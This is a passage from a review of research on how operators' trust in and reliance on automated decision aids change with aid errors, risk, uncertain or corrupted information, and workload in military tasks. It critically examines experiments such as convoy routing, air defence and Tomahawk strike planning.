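According to Scielzo and Lin's results section, one mission began with three good recommendations and ended with two bad ones, while another began with three bad ones and ended with two good ones. Trust was high in the first mission and did not differ significantly from trust in a mission where all the advice was good. Trust was low in the second and did not differ significantly from trust in a mission where all the advice was bad. They infer that early accuracy anchors trust and that later changes in accuracy do little to shift it.

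If they are right, this conflicts with Lee and Moray's equation, in which two good trials would restore most of the lost trust. But the comparison uses trust scores for whole missions, and three of the five recommendations came before the change, so the scores would mainly reflect the earlier recommendations even if participants adjusted promptly. Ratings from the last two targets alone would be a better test.

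Scielzo and Lin also suggest that trust reset with each new mission, perhaps because the aid's accuracy was so unpredictable from one mission to the next. Their participants flew four missions in one session. A squadron that used the same aid for months would have more reason to carry its trust or distrust from one flight to another.

### Taking the model into combat

Raeth and Reising tried to adapt Lee and Moray's equation for fighter aircraft. They wanted the cockpit to predict how much a pilot trusted the automation, so that the automation could take over as much work as the pilot would accept. They kept the original coefficients but extended the fault scale to cover complete failure, and they replaced the previous trial with a weighted average over many past moments. They also added danger, defined as the chance that a hazardous event occurs multiplied by the chance that it injures or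 kills someone. In their version, trust recovers less fully after a failure when the danger has been high.

The model predicted pilots' trust during an imaginary three-hour ground attack in which the decision aid failed for five minutes as the aircraft entered the target area and again as it left. An experienced pilot's trust fell to 46 percent of its maximum in the first failure and 45 percent in the second. An inexperienced pilot's fell to 45 and then 42 percent. When the aid failed seven times, trust fell as low as 19 percent for the experienced pilot and 14 percent for the inexperienced one, but the inexperienced pilot's trust returned to 90 percent about 17 minutes sooner.

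No pilot took part in these runs, so the figures show only what the assumptions imply. The two simulated pilots differ because Raeth and Reising assumed that inexperienced pilots give recent events much more weight. They gave danger the same weight as past faults and past performance because they found no reason in the literature to do otherwise. Victor Riley, whose experiments suggested the danger term, pointed out that the pasteurisation plant ran much more slowly than air combat, where decisions come second by second.

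Experiments with combat tasks support the general direction of the model. Trust was higher when the advice was good in Scielzo and Lin's simulator, and Dzindolet's students lost trust after seeing errors while they searched for soldiers. The evidence from a military task that an explanation can restore trust also comes from those students. But the estimates of how fast trust fades and recovers come from the pasteurisation plant, and the evidence that trust falls further after a bad outcome comes from a test of memory for pictures. A combat game has included late feedback, but there is no published analysis of trust in that game. Predicting a crew's trust from minute to minute would require estimating the model's coefficients again with military operators and including the time they take to find out that the aid was wrong.

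## Does higher risk make operators trust the aid more or less?

Raeth and Reising had to guess how strongly danger affects a pilot's trust because they found no answer in the literature. In experiments on risk, people tend to check an aid's advice more often when a mistake would have worse consequences, but their trust ratings hardly change. It is still unclear whether danger makes people turn to a machine or to a human adviser, because the two main experiments on that question found opposite results.

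### Three things called risk

Researchers have used "risk" to mean three different things, and an operator has good reason to respond differently to each. A commander might have to send a convoy through a hostile city, with software that recommends a route based on the record of past bombings. Risk could then mean the harm an ambush would do, which is greater if the trucks carry troops than if they carry blankets. It could also mean the chance of an ambush on whatever route the commander picks, or the chance that the software is wrong, perhaps because its record is a month old.

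The software doesn't become less accurate when troops climb into the trucks, so greater harm is no reason to believe it less. It isn't even a reason to change advisers. If the software recommends one route and an intelligence officer recommends another, the commander should take the software's route when

chance of ambush on the software's route × harm < chance of ambush on the officer's route × harm

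The harm cancels out, provided an ambush would be equally bad on both routes. (Combat identification is different, because shooting a friend and sparing an enemy have different costs.)

Greater harm does make checking more worthwhile. If r is the aid's reliability, L is the loss from following wrong advice, and k is the cost of a check that always finds the right answer, then checking pays when

(1 − r) × L > k

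An operator who checks the aid only when the risk is higher may trust it just as much as when the risk is lower. For example, if the aid is right 80 percent of the time and a check loses the operator 10 points, checking is worthwhile when a mistake loses 100 points, because it prevents an average loss of 20. When a mistake loses only 40 points, the average loss prevented is 8, which is less than the 10 points lost by checking.

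The effect of danger on trust depends on the aid. A route planner built on data about past bombings may work best in districts with a long record of them and worst where the enemy has just arrived. The chance that the aid is wrong is the simplest case because it should lower trust directly. Experimenters vary this chance when they vary the aid's reliability.

*The importance of incorporating risk into human-automation trust* (Stuck, Tomlinson and Walker, 2022) lists both perceived risk, or how risky a situation seems, and a person's general willingness to take risks as factors that might affect trust. Two commanders looking at the same map can disagree about how dangerous the situation is, or agree about the danger but differ in how much of it they will accept.

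People don't necessarily follow the calculation, and there are three competing predictions about how danger affects them. The first is that it makes them favour a human adviser, whom they can question and hold responsible. *In Automation We Trust* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) opens with an example from 2002, when a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were on a collision course. One crew received an automated instruction to descend and the other to climb. The second crew instead followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, and the planes collided.

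The second prediction is that people rely more on the aid when the risk is higher, because they think machines are more accurate and want accuracy most when a mistake would be serious. Earlier research found that people see automated tools as more accurate than humans, but *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* (Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, 2024) points to more recent evidence against this. The third prediction is that people stop relying on any adviser and check for themselves.

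### An officer and a map disagree

In *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*, Lyons and Stokes (2011) had forty people choose a convoy's route in a computer task called Convoy Leader, using explicit advice from a human and information from an automated map. The three scenarios had low, moderate and high potential for attack. People followed the human less often when the danger was high, which suggests that they relied more on the map. However, they reported no difference between their intentions to rely on the human and on the automation.

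This seems to support the second prediction, but raising the danger may also have changed the evidence about which route was safer. In an outline of a very similar experiment, Lyons and colleagues planned to vary vulnerability by changing how often bombs had gone off and where enemy forces were, both of which a map of this kind displays. For example, the low-danger scenario might show three past bombings on the officer's route and two on the map's route, while the high-danger scenario shows twelve and two. Anyone who can read the map would then have a much better reason to reject the officer's route in the high-danger scenario, so rejecting it would not show that danger itself makes people trust machines more.

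Pearson and two colleagues instead questioned whether the human officer's advice was equally consistent across the three scenarios. Each participant went through all three, so if the officer gave a strange recommendation early on, people might have discounted the officer's advice from then on, whatever the danger.

In their own experiment, 126 students, 19 years old on average, did the same task through an online survey but made only one decision. The map showed three routes through a war-torn city, along with past bomb sites and areas of insurgent activity. It implicitly favoured the route with the fewest bomb sites and the least enemy territory beside it. In a 30-second video, an intelligence officer recommended a different route, based on separate information. Neither the map nor the officer favoured the third. Some students saw the map first, some the officer first, and some both together.

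After choosing, the students filled in questionnaires about their trust in the officer and in the map, then rated their workload and, on a single five-point item, how risky the situation had seemed. Students who saw more risk trusted the officer more, with trust 0.23 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation increase in perceived risk (p = .004). Perceived risk had no such link with trust in the map. Students who reported a higher workload trusted the map less (standardised coefficient −0.25, p = .005). A generally trusting disposition predicted trust in both the officer and the map more strongly than perceived risk or workload did.

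Pearson and colleagues describe this as people trusting humans more in riskier situations, which goes further than their design allows. Every student faced the same situation and rated its risk after making up their mind about the advisers. A student who found the officer convincing may have thought the city was more dangerous because the officer said so. In that case, trust raised perceived risk rather than the reverse. The workload result has a similar weakness, and the workload questionnaire also had poor internal consistency (0.49, compared with 0.87 and 0.90 for the trust questionnaires). Pearson and colleagues attribute this to items such as physical effort, which make little sense for someone clicking a mouse.

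*Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids* (Pearson, Welk and colleagues, 2016), a companion paper apparently on the same 126 students, reports their route choices. Slightly more students followed the officer than the map, but the difference wasn't significant. Perceived risk and workload predicted the students' trust ratings but not whether they followed the officer or the map. In the other convoy experiment, danger changed behaviour but not stated intentions, so the two experiments conflict less than they seem to.

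The preference for humans is easier to find outside the military. The Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions* summarises research from 2021 on consequential choices in areas such as health care and finance. Participants gave an answer, received a recommendation from an AI or a human expert, and answered again. They moved further towards the human expert's advice, and the size of the difference varied with the context. This is a better measure than a single route choice because it shows how far the advice moved each person. But it compares kinds of adviser, so it doesn't show whether higher stakes widen the gap. *Trusting under risk* (Fahnenstich, Rieger and Roesler, 2024) compares human and AI decision support with risk as a factor, though not in a combat task.

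### Putting money at stake

An experimenter who sets the stakes can tell whether they caused a change in trust. For *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, a study done for the US Air Force, Shaw (2022) gave each of 30 participants $50 before a seven-minute air defence game. Participants at low risk would lose $10 if they scored below a set mark, and those at high risk would lose $40. Each participant used four drones to guard one zone, while an autonomous teammate did the same with four more in the zone next door. The teammate acted on its own, so it was not strictly a decision aid. But participants could destroy enemies in its zone, and Shaw treated each such intervention as a sign of low trust.

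Participants with $40 at stake intervened more. Fewer enemies got past them, but they didn't score significantly higher. Shaw concludes that people may rely too little on automation when the stakes are high and make unnecessary work for themselves.

The scoring rules show when an intervention was sensible. Destroying a "red" enemy in the teammate's zone earned 50 points if the teammate did it and 30 if the participant did. If the enemy got through, the participant lost 30. With q as the chance that the teammate would succeed, leaving the enemy alone was worth 50q − 30(1 − q) points on average, while intervening was worth 30 to a participant who was sure to hit it. Intervening therefore scored more on average when q was below 0.75. The less valuable "orange" enemies, worth 25, 15 and −15 points for the same three outcomes, give the same threshold.

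That threshold is 0.75 whether the participant stands to lose $10 or $40, so the larger sum gave participants no reason to think differently about the teammate, though it did give them a reason to try harder. Someone who tries harder clears their own zone sooner and has time to chase enemies in the teammate's zone, without thinking any worse of the teammate. These interventions weren't obviously unnecessary, because more enemies got through the teammate's zone than through the participants' own.

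Satterfield's doctoral dissertation from Shaw's university, *The Influence of Risk on Trust in Automation*, reports two studies. The first compares trust in an autonomous teammate at low and high risk and is probably the same experiment, so it shouldn't count as separate support. The second tested whether experience with the automation changes the effect of risk. Trust fell when people had seen the automation fail in training, but the evidence that trust falls as risk rises was mixed. It makes sense that failures had the clearer effect, because operators learn something about the automation from its failures but not from a bigger potential loss.

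*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment that comes closest to a command decision. Participants had to choose the best unmanned vehicle for each mission, with advice from an aid that was sometimes wrong. A financial incentive scheme made some decisions riskier than others. Participants could check the advice with a calculator, but they lost money each time they did, just as a real operator would lose time.

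When a decision carried more risk, participants checked more often, were more likely to reject wrong advice, and reported a higher workload. The checking formula predicts this when L rises and people's opinion of the aid stays the same. This is also better evidence than Shaw's interventions, because the extra effort here went into checking the advice and caught mistakes in it. A commander who wants operators to catch errors might reasonably accept the extra workload.

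Loft and colleagues also gave one group an aid that showed more of its reasoning. This group checked less and didn't take the extra time over risky decisions that people otherwise took, but its decisions were no more accurate. Loft and colleagues consider the reduced time and checking a benefit. That is right if the display gave people the information they had been using the calculator to find. But if it only reassured them, an operator might skip a check on the one occasion when it mattered, and overall accuracy might not show this.

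### Trust may matter only when something is at stake

Patton's review found that people's trust ratings barely predict their use of automation. One possible reason is that most participants faced no consequences for a wrong answer, so a student who distrusted an aid might follow it anyway to finish sooner.

Chancey (2016), in *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, tested this idea with the 88 people whose flight task came up earlier. Half of them, the high-risk group, believed that performing poorly would keep them in the laboratory longer without extra pay. Trust explained the effect of false alarms on people's responses only in this group, where more false alarms lowered trust and lower trust made people respond to fewer alarms. The journal version, *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, therefore proposes that trust explains behaviour only if the operator has a clear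 choice about whether to depend on the system and runs some risk by depending on it.

With 44 people in each group, a link can easily reach significance in one group and miss it in another by chance. But a later project found much the same. For a doctoral dissertation in German, Steffen Hösterey built a virtual reality task in which people had to walk out on a ramp that would break if they had made a mistake. The ramp was half a metre above the ground in some trials and 70 metres in others. An aid helped them work out how to protect the ramp. It was always right, but they didn't know that and were instructed to verify its output. The aid only narrowed down the possibilities for one group, and gave the other a full diagnosis.

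People with the full diagnosis checked fewer readings than the others, as is usual with decision automation. They checked more at 70 metres than at half a metre, which narrowed the gap between the groups but didn't close it. Their trust ratings didn't differ between the two heights. Hösterey later varied the aid's reliability and tested which measures of trust could explain the effect of reliability on behaviour. Only the answers to a single question about trust could explain it, and only under risk.

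If people check more when they have something to lose, then older decision-aid experiments without stakes, probably including Rovira's sensor-to-shooter task, may exaggerate how readily operators accept a recommendation unchecked. They may also understate how well trust ratings predict behaviour in the field. Neither error is likely to be large, because people at 70 metres still checked less with a decision aid than with an information aid, and Hösterey concludes that even under risk, trust ratings are only a limited substitute for watching what people do.

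### Pilots who used an alarm they didn't trust

Danger can also keep people using an aid they no longer trust. *Effect Of False Alarm Rate On Pilot Use And Trust Of Automation* (Cafarelli and Hansman, 2010) describes an experiment in which US Air Force F-16 pilots flew combat and non-combat missions in a high-fidelity simulator. (The report's series number is 98-4, so the work probably dates from the late 1990s.) The pilots used a sensor that warned of incoming missiles, offered two levels of automation, and had one of three false-alarm rates.

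As false alarms became more common, the pilots trusted the sensor less and preferred the lower level of automation. They reacted more slowly to its warnings, and more missiles hit them. But even pilots who expressed little trust preferred some automation to none. Cafarelli and Hansman attribute this preference to the balance of benefits and drawbacks, and to the extreme difficulty and danger of the task.

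As an invented example, if evading a missile that isn't there loses 1 point and failing to evade a real one loses 100, a warning that is right only one time in ten is still worth obeying. Over ten such warnings, obeying them all loses 9 points, while ignoring them all loses 100. So the pilot is right to distrust the sensor but still leave it on. The slower reactions suggest that low trust delayed the pilot's response, which a record of whether the sensor was switched on wouldn't have shown.

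The study included both combat and non-combat missions, but its main results compare false-alarm rates. They show how pilots treat an unreliable aid in a hazardous task, without showing whether the hazard itself raised or lowered their trust.

### Why the results disagree

| Study | Source of risk | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyons and Stokes | Convoy scenarios with low, moderate or high potential for attack | Route choice; stated intentions | Less reliance on the human at high danger; intentions unchanged |
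| Pearson and colleagues | None set; students rated how risky one scenario seemed | Trust questionnaires; route choice | Higher perceived risk went with more trust in the human, but not with route choice |
| Shaw, probably also Satterfield's first study | Possible loss of $10 or $40 | Interventions in the teammate's zone | More interventions at $40 |
| Loft and colleagues | Money riding on each decision | Checking; response to wrong advice | More checking and more rejection of wrong advice at high risk |
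| Chancey | Threat of a longer session | Whether trust linked alarm errors to responses | Link found only at high risk |
| Hösterey | Virtual height | Checking; trust ratings | More checking of the decision aid at height; ratings unchanged |
| Cafarelli and Hansman | Simulated missile attack, with three false-alarm rates | Trust; preferred level of automation | Trust fell with false alarms, but pilots kept some automation on |

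Much of the disagreement comes from the choices that each experiment offered. The convoy experiments let people who were nervous about relying on software ask someone else, Shaw's game let them take over the task, and Loft's calculator let them check the software's work. The same wish for more certainty could therefore show up as trust in a human, an intervention or a check. Shaw predicted that risk would lower trust partly because of a 2010 experiment by Perkins and colleagues, in which people relied less on a route-planning aid when the route was more hazardous. In both that experiment and Lyons and Stokes's convoy task, people were less willing to follow recommendations when the danger was greater. The results seem to conflict because the recommendations came from the aid in Perkins's experiment and from a human in the convoy task, where participants turned towards the map instead.

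That reading also fits the checking results, and even the choice of the third route, which neither adviser had recommended, but it is only a guess from a few small experiments. In *Leading the Convoy*, more of the special operations soldiers than the students took that third route. The soldiers saw less risk in the situation than the students did, so danger can't explain their choice.

A better convoy experiment would vary the potential harm without changing the evidence. The map and the officer's advice would stay the same, but the trucks would carry supplies for some participants and troops for others. Participants should also be able to pay for a drone to fly over one route before they commit. If higher stakes lead them to buy more drone flights but don't change how often they follow the officer rather than the map, then stakes affect checking but not the choice of adviser. If that choice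 changes as well, one of the first two predictions has some support.

### Can points, money or a story stand in for lives?

Every experiment on risk uses a substitute for combat danger, because ethics boards would not let researchers expose participants to gunfire. Points are the weakest substitute because they are worth nothing after the session. Money is a stronger one, but Shaw's participants were risking $50 that the experimenter had just given them, and those who failed at high risk still left with a $10 gain.

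The size of the stake matters, as well as whether there is one. Shaw cites research on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. People are more willing to accept a low offer when the total is larger, because punishing a mean offer then costs them more. It is therefore not safe to assume that people behave the same way when $40 is at stake as when the lives of a truckload of soldiers are.

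People may not feel the risk that a scenario describes. The special operations members and the students read about the same convoy but disagreed about how risky it was. The wording of a scenario also affects how people judge it. In a 2025 experiment, 274 students read about one of two military operations that might kill civilians, either a strike on a wanted man or the clearing of explosives from a village. Some were told that the operation had a 50 percent chance of success, and others that it had a 50 percent chance of failure. Those who read about success rated the operation as more desirable (6.43 against 5.88), but they were no more likely to order it.

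Half of those students also read a version that an AI tool had put into plain language, and they rated the operation as more desirable than students who read only the military jargon (6.48 against 5.74). Again, their decisions didn't differ. Since they had read the original too, the higher ratings may have come from reading a second version rather than from the AI's wording. The AI gave no advice in this experiment and risk was the same for everyone, so it didn't test how risk affects trust. But it does show that the description alone can change people's ratings, and an experimenter who writes a more frightening story for the high-risk group changes the description as well as the danger.

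Virtual height comes closer to making people fear for their own bodies, and Hösterey's participants did rate the 70-metre ramp as riskier. Their sense of risk faded within the session, most of all at the greater height. People get used to real danger too, so this fading isn't purely a flaw of the laboratory. A crew in its fifth month under fire may check an aid's advice less than a volunteer in the first ten minutes on a virtual ramp. If so, studies that simulate risk could overestimate the caution of experienced troops and underestimate that of new ones.

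Another approach is to put participants under pressure from other people. McGuire and Bernkopf, in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions with Automation*, combined payment with the Trier Social Stress Test, in which people give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of a panel. Performing before judges is fairly similar to one part of working in a command post. But this stress doesn't depend on whether the operator follows the aid, so it makes the aid's advice harder to check without giving the operator more reason to check it.

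All of these substitutes also make the participant bear the loss, whether by losing money, staying late or falling off the ramp. In a command post, accepting bad advice often kills someone other than the operator, such as the convoy's drivers, a friendly patrol or a family in the next building. The operator faces an inquiry, and may think about how the decision will look there. Some operators might follow the software because that is easier to defend, while others might refuse because they don't want to explain why they let a machine choose. An experimenter could test these effects without endangering anyone, by making participants justify their decisions to an officer afterwards or by taking the money for a mistake from another participant.

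Financial penalties are an adequate substitute for real danger for some purposes. Loft's participants checked more when a mistake cost them more money, and there is no obvious reason why that should reverse when lives are at stake. But the sums in these experiments are far too small to show how much more a real operator would check.

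## How do uncertain information and workload affect trust?

To check an aid's advice, an operator needs good information and enough time, both of which are often missing in combat. Uncertain information makes it hard to judge how good an aid is, and a heavy workload can make operators rely on an aid more without trusting it more.

### One missed strike, three possible causes

Suppose an aid combines drone video with an informant's phone call and reports four vehicles in a wood. The artillery fires, and the drone then shows that the wood is empty. The vehicles may have driven off while the crews were loading, which is uncertainty about the battlefield that a better aid would not remove. The informant may have named the wrong wood, which is uncertainty about the quality of a source. Or both sources may have been right and the aid may have merged reports of two different groups of vehicles,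 which is uncertainty about the aid itself.

Each cause calls for a different response. The staff could fire sooner, give the informant less weight, or check how the aid combines reports. But the empty wood looks the same in all three cases. Suppose the vehicles get away in time on 20 percent of strikes, the source is wrong on 10 percent, the aid makes an error of its own on 5 percent, and any one of these makes the strike miss. If they occur independently, the chance of a miss is

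1 − (0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.316

The aid erred in only about 16 percent of those misses (0.05 / 0.316). Staff who blamed the aid for every miss would think it failed on almost a third of strikes, when it fails on one in twenty.

People probably do tend to make this mistake. Yang and colleagues found that bad advice reduces trust in an aid more when the final outcome is also bad, even though their participants learned the right answer each time. *Studies and Analyses of Vulnerabilities in Aided Adversarial Decision Making* (Llinas, Drury and colleagues, 1998) describes other ways in which people misread feedback. People give too little weight to chance, pay more attention to results that seem to support their decision, and have trouble learning from results that arrive late. A staff might therefore blame the informant for the empty wood if it likes the aid, or the software if it never wanted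 the aid.

### More reports about the same target

In 2016, US Army researchers and university colleagues published two experiments on whether collecting more information helps when a battlefield is uncertain. Participants played a computer game in which they searched for hidden people or things, called high-value targets.

In the first experiment, 24 civilian employees of the Army Research Laboratory played alone on a map of 14 by 14 squares. A new stationary target appeared every 15 seconds, and the player could send any of four units to capture it. Players couldn't see the targets but received written reports of their locations. Each report had a 50 percent chance of being right, and wrong reports were off by one square. Players received one, five or nine reports about each target, depending on the round.

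The extra reports were useful in principle. If one report put a target at C7 and another at C9, the target had to be at C8. The researchers wrote an algorithm that combined the reports perfectly and moved its units under the same rules as the players. It captured targets much faster with five or nine reports than with one, though going from five to nine helped less.

Players did not capture targets faster when they had more reports. They took 19.1 seconds on average with one report and 21.1 seconds with either five or nine, and the differences weren't significant (p = .62). An experiment with 24 people could miss a small benefit, but these players clearly did not benefit as the algorithm did. Software therefore seems well suited to combining unreliable reports. No player had the algorithm as an aid, so the experiment can't show whether people would have trusted its answers.

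### Pairs with mislabelled sources

The second experiment used 28 pairs of students. One partner, the intelligence officer, read the reports and marked likely locations on the map. The other, the operations officer, moved the units. Two sources now supplied the reports, one 90 percent accurate and the other 10 percent. Each pair played one round with no information about the sources' accuracy, one with correct accuracy labels on the screen, and one with those labels reversed.

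Pairs took 11.2 seconds per target with correct labels, 13.2 seconds with none and 17.0 seconds with reversed labels. Reversed labels slowed pairs significantly compared with both other rounds, but pairs were not significantly faster with correct labels than with none.

One reason may be that careful players could work out which source was better without a label. Each source sent two reports per target. The good source's two reports would name the same square about 81 percent of the time, while the bad source's would do so about 21 percent of the time if its errors were equally likely in every direction. Pairs with reversed labels had the same clue but were still slower, so a confident label may well outweigh evidence on the screen. In any aid that rates its sources, a wrong rating could therefore do more harm than a missing one.

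In half the pairs, both partners were shown all the reports, the source labels and the messages from the units. In the other half, each partner was shown only what their role required. Seeing everything did not significantly change how fast pairs captured targets, but partners who saw everything rated their situation awareness, or grasp of what was going on, lower (3.04 against 3.32 on a four-point scale). They also trusted each other less (3.42 against 3.76 out of 4, p = .02).

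This measure of trust came from a single question about how much the player trusted the other player, so it reflects trust between human teammates, not trust in an aid. The questionnaire also included questions about trust in each of the two sources, which would have been closer to trust in an aid, but the published results cover only trust in the partner.

The researchers suggest that people who can see their partner's information start to second-guess the partner. The game logs only partly support this. Operations officers who saw everything did not, on average, act significantly earlier relative to their partners' advice, but their timing varied more, and the rounds where it varied most were slow. The lower trust may also have been deserved, because someone who sees the raw reports can see a partner's mistakes. Players rated their own situation awareness, so the lower scores may reflect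 less confidence in themselves rather than less understanding.

### When the enemy may have corrupted the data

The sources in that game were wrong by chance, but an enemy who can alter an aid's data can choose when the aid is wrong and about what. Llinas and colleagues, writing for the US Air Force, pointed out that earlier research on trust in automation had not considered this case. Their report is an analysis rather than an experiment, and it concerns an aid that combines data from many sensors to estimate the situation and the threat.

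They argue that an attack can look like an intermittent fault. The aid then seems more erratic than it is, and operators may stop trusting parts of it that still work. If so, they would intervene more often and add to their workload. An attacker can also exploit operators' habit of attending to cues that have recently proved useful, by letting them succeed with certain cues for a while and then making those cues false.

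An aid's past record is therefore weaker evidence in war than in a factory. Suppose, as an invented example, that an aid is right 95 percent of the time with clean data and 40 percent of the time with corrupted data, and that the operator alone is right 80 percent of the time. If q is the chance that an enemy has corrupted the data, the aid is right with probability

0.95 × (1 − q) + 0.40 × q

This falls below 0.80 when q is above 0.27. If all errors are equally bad and there is time to work by hand, an operator with good reason to estimate q at 0.30 should stop following the aid, even if it hasn't yet made an error.

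The possibility of tampering also changes how much an operator should learn from one error. If nobody could have touched the data, an occasional error is just what the operator should expect from an aid that is right 95 percent of the time. But suppose there was a 5 percent chance of tampering to begin with. After one confirmed error, that chance becomes

(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.39

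That is above the threshold, so the operator should set the aid aside until someone has checked the data. A researcher who compared this operator's low trust with the aid's excellent record would call it disuse, even though the operator's trust is well calibrated. The aid's capability depends partly on what the enemy has done to it, so calibrating trust includes suspecting interference when there is good reason to.

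Unjustified suspicion is harmful because it makes people give up a good aid. An enemy might cause this by making operators falsely believe that it had tampered with the data. To help operators tell real tampering from false alarms, Llinas and colleagues recommend letting them learn how the aid behaves with clean data and building in a way to detect intruders.

Further work at their university, the State University of New York at Buffalo, produced the trust questionnaire by Jian and colleagues and the experiment on sabotage and hardware faults in *Assessment of operator trust in and utilization of automated decision aids*. *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, Daly's 2002 master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, reviews this research and a 2001 experiment by Fields. In Fields's command and control simulation, people who perceived an attack on their information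 behaved no less trustingly than others. Some said they had been too busy to contact the source that could verify the information, or had forgotten that they could.

### A briefing about an attack

Daly tested whether workload could explain this. Forty Air Force graduate students and officer cadets acted as weapons directors on an AWACS, a radar aircraft whose crew directs fighters and other planes. They defended an area around Malta in a microworld while software recommended what each of their aircraft should do. Directing an aircraft by hand took at least three mouse clicks and careful positioning. Accepting a recommendation took one click, and a menu command accepted all the current recommendations at once.

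Before the battle, half the participants read that everything was working normally. The other half read that an attack through the data links had made the recommendations about 15 percent less effective and reliable. Half of each group then had a light workload, and the other half handled about two and a half times as many friendly and enemy aircraft. Each condition had ten people.

| Briefing | Task load | Trust after the battle (1 to 6) | Recommendations accepted |
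|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | Low | 4.72 | 82% |
| No attack | High | 4.90 | 84% |
| Attack | Low | 3.54 | 42% |
| Attack | High | 3.38 | 62% |

The attack briefing lowered both trust and use. Among people who had read it, the heavy workload raised acceptance of recommendations from 42 to 62 percent, but trust did not differ significantly (3.54 versus 3.38). Workload made almost no difference to people who had read the normal briefing, perhaps because they were already accepting most of the recommendations.

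Daly concludes that load changes the relationship between trust and use. The evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because Daly compared the groups two at a time. It would be better to test whether load had a larger effect after one briefing than after the other. The thesis's published figures give a p-value of about .055 for that test, just above the usual .05 threshold.

Across all 40 people, trust and use had a correlation of 0.68, far above the average Patton found in the literature. Much of this correlation comes from the briefing, which lowered both trust and use. With the differences between the four groups removed, the published figures imply a correlation of about 0.44. People who trusted the software more than others in the same condition tended to use it more, but trust would be a poor predictor of any one person's use.

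It is also unclear which group behaved better, because Daly's analysis covers trust and use but not how well the groups fought. The attack existed only in the briefing, since the computers weren't powerful enough to alter the information during the game as Daly had wanted. The recommendations were as good as ever, and even a 15 percent loss of reliability might have left them worth following most of the time. The people with a light load may therefore have overreacted when they rejected more than half of the advice, in which case a heavy load happened to reduce the overreaction. If an enemy really had corrupted the recommendations, the same extra acceptance could have been disastrous.

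### Ninety seconds to make a new plan

Operators can be under pressure because they have too many aircraft to manage or too little time for a single problem. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, studied time pressure with a tool for planning Tomahawk missile strikes. The planner had to match missiles on several ships to a longer list of missions. Each missile needed the right warhead and navigation equipment for its mission, and a good plan also favoured important missions, missiles with a high chance of hitting, and ships due back in port soon. Planners could make the matches themselves or use an automated function. They knew from their training that the function always respected the warhead and navigation rules but usually didn't find the best plan.

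The analysis covers 16 people, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In one scenario, each person had five minutes to make a plan. In the other, new orders reversed the missions' priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to replan. The odds of using the automation were twice as high in the scenario with new orders (95 percent confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Overall performance did not differ significantly.

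Boussemart and colleagues attribute the extra calls to the automated function to time pressure. They found that people had used the automation about equally in the first three and a half minutes of both scenarios, so it is unlikely that one was harder from the start. But the new orders in one scenario also gave people a second problem to solve. Someone who liked to begin every plan with the automated function would have called it twice in that scenario, even without time pressure. A scenario with new orders and plenty of time would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

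The experiment did not measure trust, but the interviews afterwards give some idea of it. Some participants refused to use an unfamiliar algorithm they knew was imperfect, and felt they could do better by hand. They seemed to have the most trouble when the orders changed. An experienced Air Force officer, used to planning flights with a computer, considered the automated plan good enough. The participant with the best score under time pressure also trusted the algorithm, used it after the new orders, and then improved its plan by changing a pair of missiles.

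Several others said they should have used the automation after the orders changed but had been under too much pressure to think of it. So pressure can keep people from using an aid as well as lead them to use it.

### An unreliable aid and a radio to answer

In *The Effects of Automation Reliability and Multi-tasking on Trust and Reliance*, Guznov, Nelson and colleagues (2015) varied both workload and the aid's reliability. Forty-eight people searched for insurgents in video from a simulated ground robot. An aid marked insurgents and other people on a map, and the operator accepted or rejected each marking. The aid was scripted to be right 93, 75 or 55 percent of the time, depending on the group. Everyone did the search once on its own and once while also pressing buttons to match radio commands addressed to the call sign "Arrow".

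Participants judged the aid's reliability poorly. On average, they estimated its three levels of reliability at 84, 64 and 60 percent. They could tell the most reliable aid from the other two, but not the 75 percent aid from the 55 percent one. Their trust ratings followed the same pattern, so their trust had poor resolution in Lee and See's terms.

The radio task did not affect trust ratings or estimates of reliability. But people with the worst aid agreed with it more often when they also had to answer the radio, an average of 8.5 times compared with 7.4 without it. Guznov and colleagues conclude that the extra task took attention away from evaluating the aid.

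That is plausible, but agreeing more often with a bad aid isn't necessarily a mistake. The worst aid made seven errors, so at 55 percent reliability it got eight or nine markings right. A perfect operator would therefore have agreed with it eight or nine times. People without the radio task agreed less often than that, so they must have rejected some correct markings. Search performance also did not differ significantly between the two conditions. To show over-reliance, the researchers would have to count how often people accepted wrong markings. The statistics also imply that the analysis of reliance included only 36 of the 48 people, or about 12 with each aid.

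### Why reliance can rise when trust doesn't

Daly and Guznov and colleagues both found that operators relied more on automation under load but did not trust it more. This may be because using the aid saves time. For example, an operator might be able to solve a targeting problem by hand in 15 seconds and be right 90 percent of the time. The operator believes that the aid is right only 70 percent of the time, but accepting its answer takes almost no time.

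With four targets a minute, the operator can do them all by hand and expects to get 3.6 right. With ten targets a minute, the operator still has time to do only four by hand. Accepting the aid's answers for the other six should add 4.2 correct decisions, and ignoring them would add none. Reliance rises from zero to 60 percent, while the operator's estimate of the aid's accuracy stays at 70 percent. Even if that estimate fell to 50 percent, accepting the six answers would still be better than ignoring the targets. An operator's trust can therefore fall as reliance rises, and both changes can be rational.

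Similarly, in Zhang and Yang's work on monitoring and Ranes and colleagues' work on automation prompts, behaviour changed with workload in ways that trust ratings did not reflect.

The evidence that workload lowers trust is weaker. In the convoy task, Pearson and colleagues found only a correlation between higher workload and lower trust in the map. Ranes and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Park and others in which people reported more workload as they lost trust in unreliable automation, which makes sense because people who distrust an aid have to spend effort checking it. Trust ratings hardly changed in experiments by Daly and by Guznov and colleagues, who set the workload themselves.

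The kind of extra work may matter as much as the amount. In one laboratory experiment with several kinds of distraction, people complied with an aid more when they had a second task, unless that task involved listening to words, which made them comply less. They also trusted the aid less with that task than with some of the others. The radio task in the insurgent search also involved listening to words, yet people agreed with the aid more when they had that task, at least with the worst aid. The two results are hard to reconcile without knowing how much effort each aid took to use.

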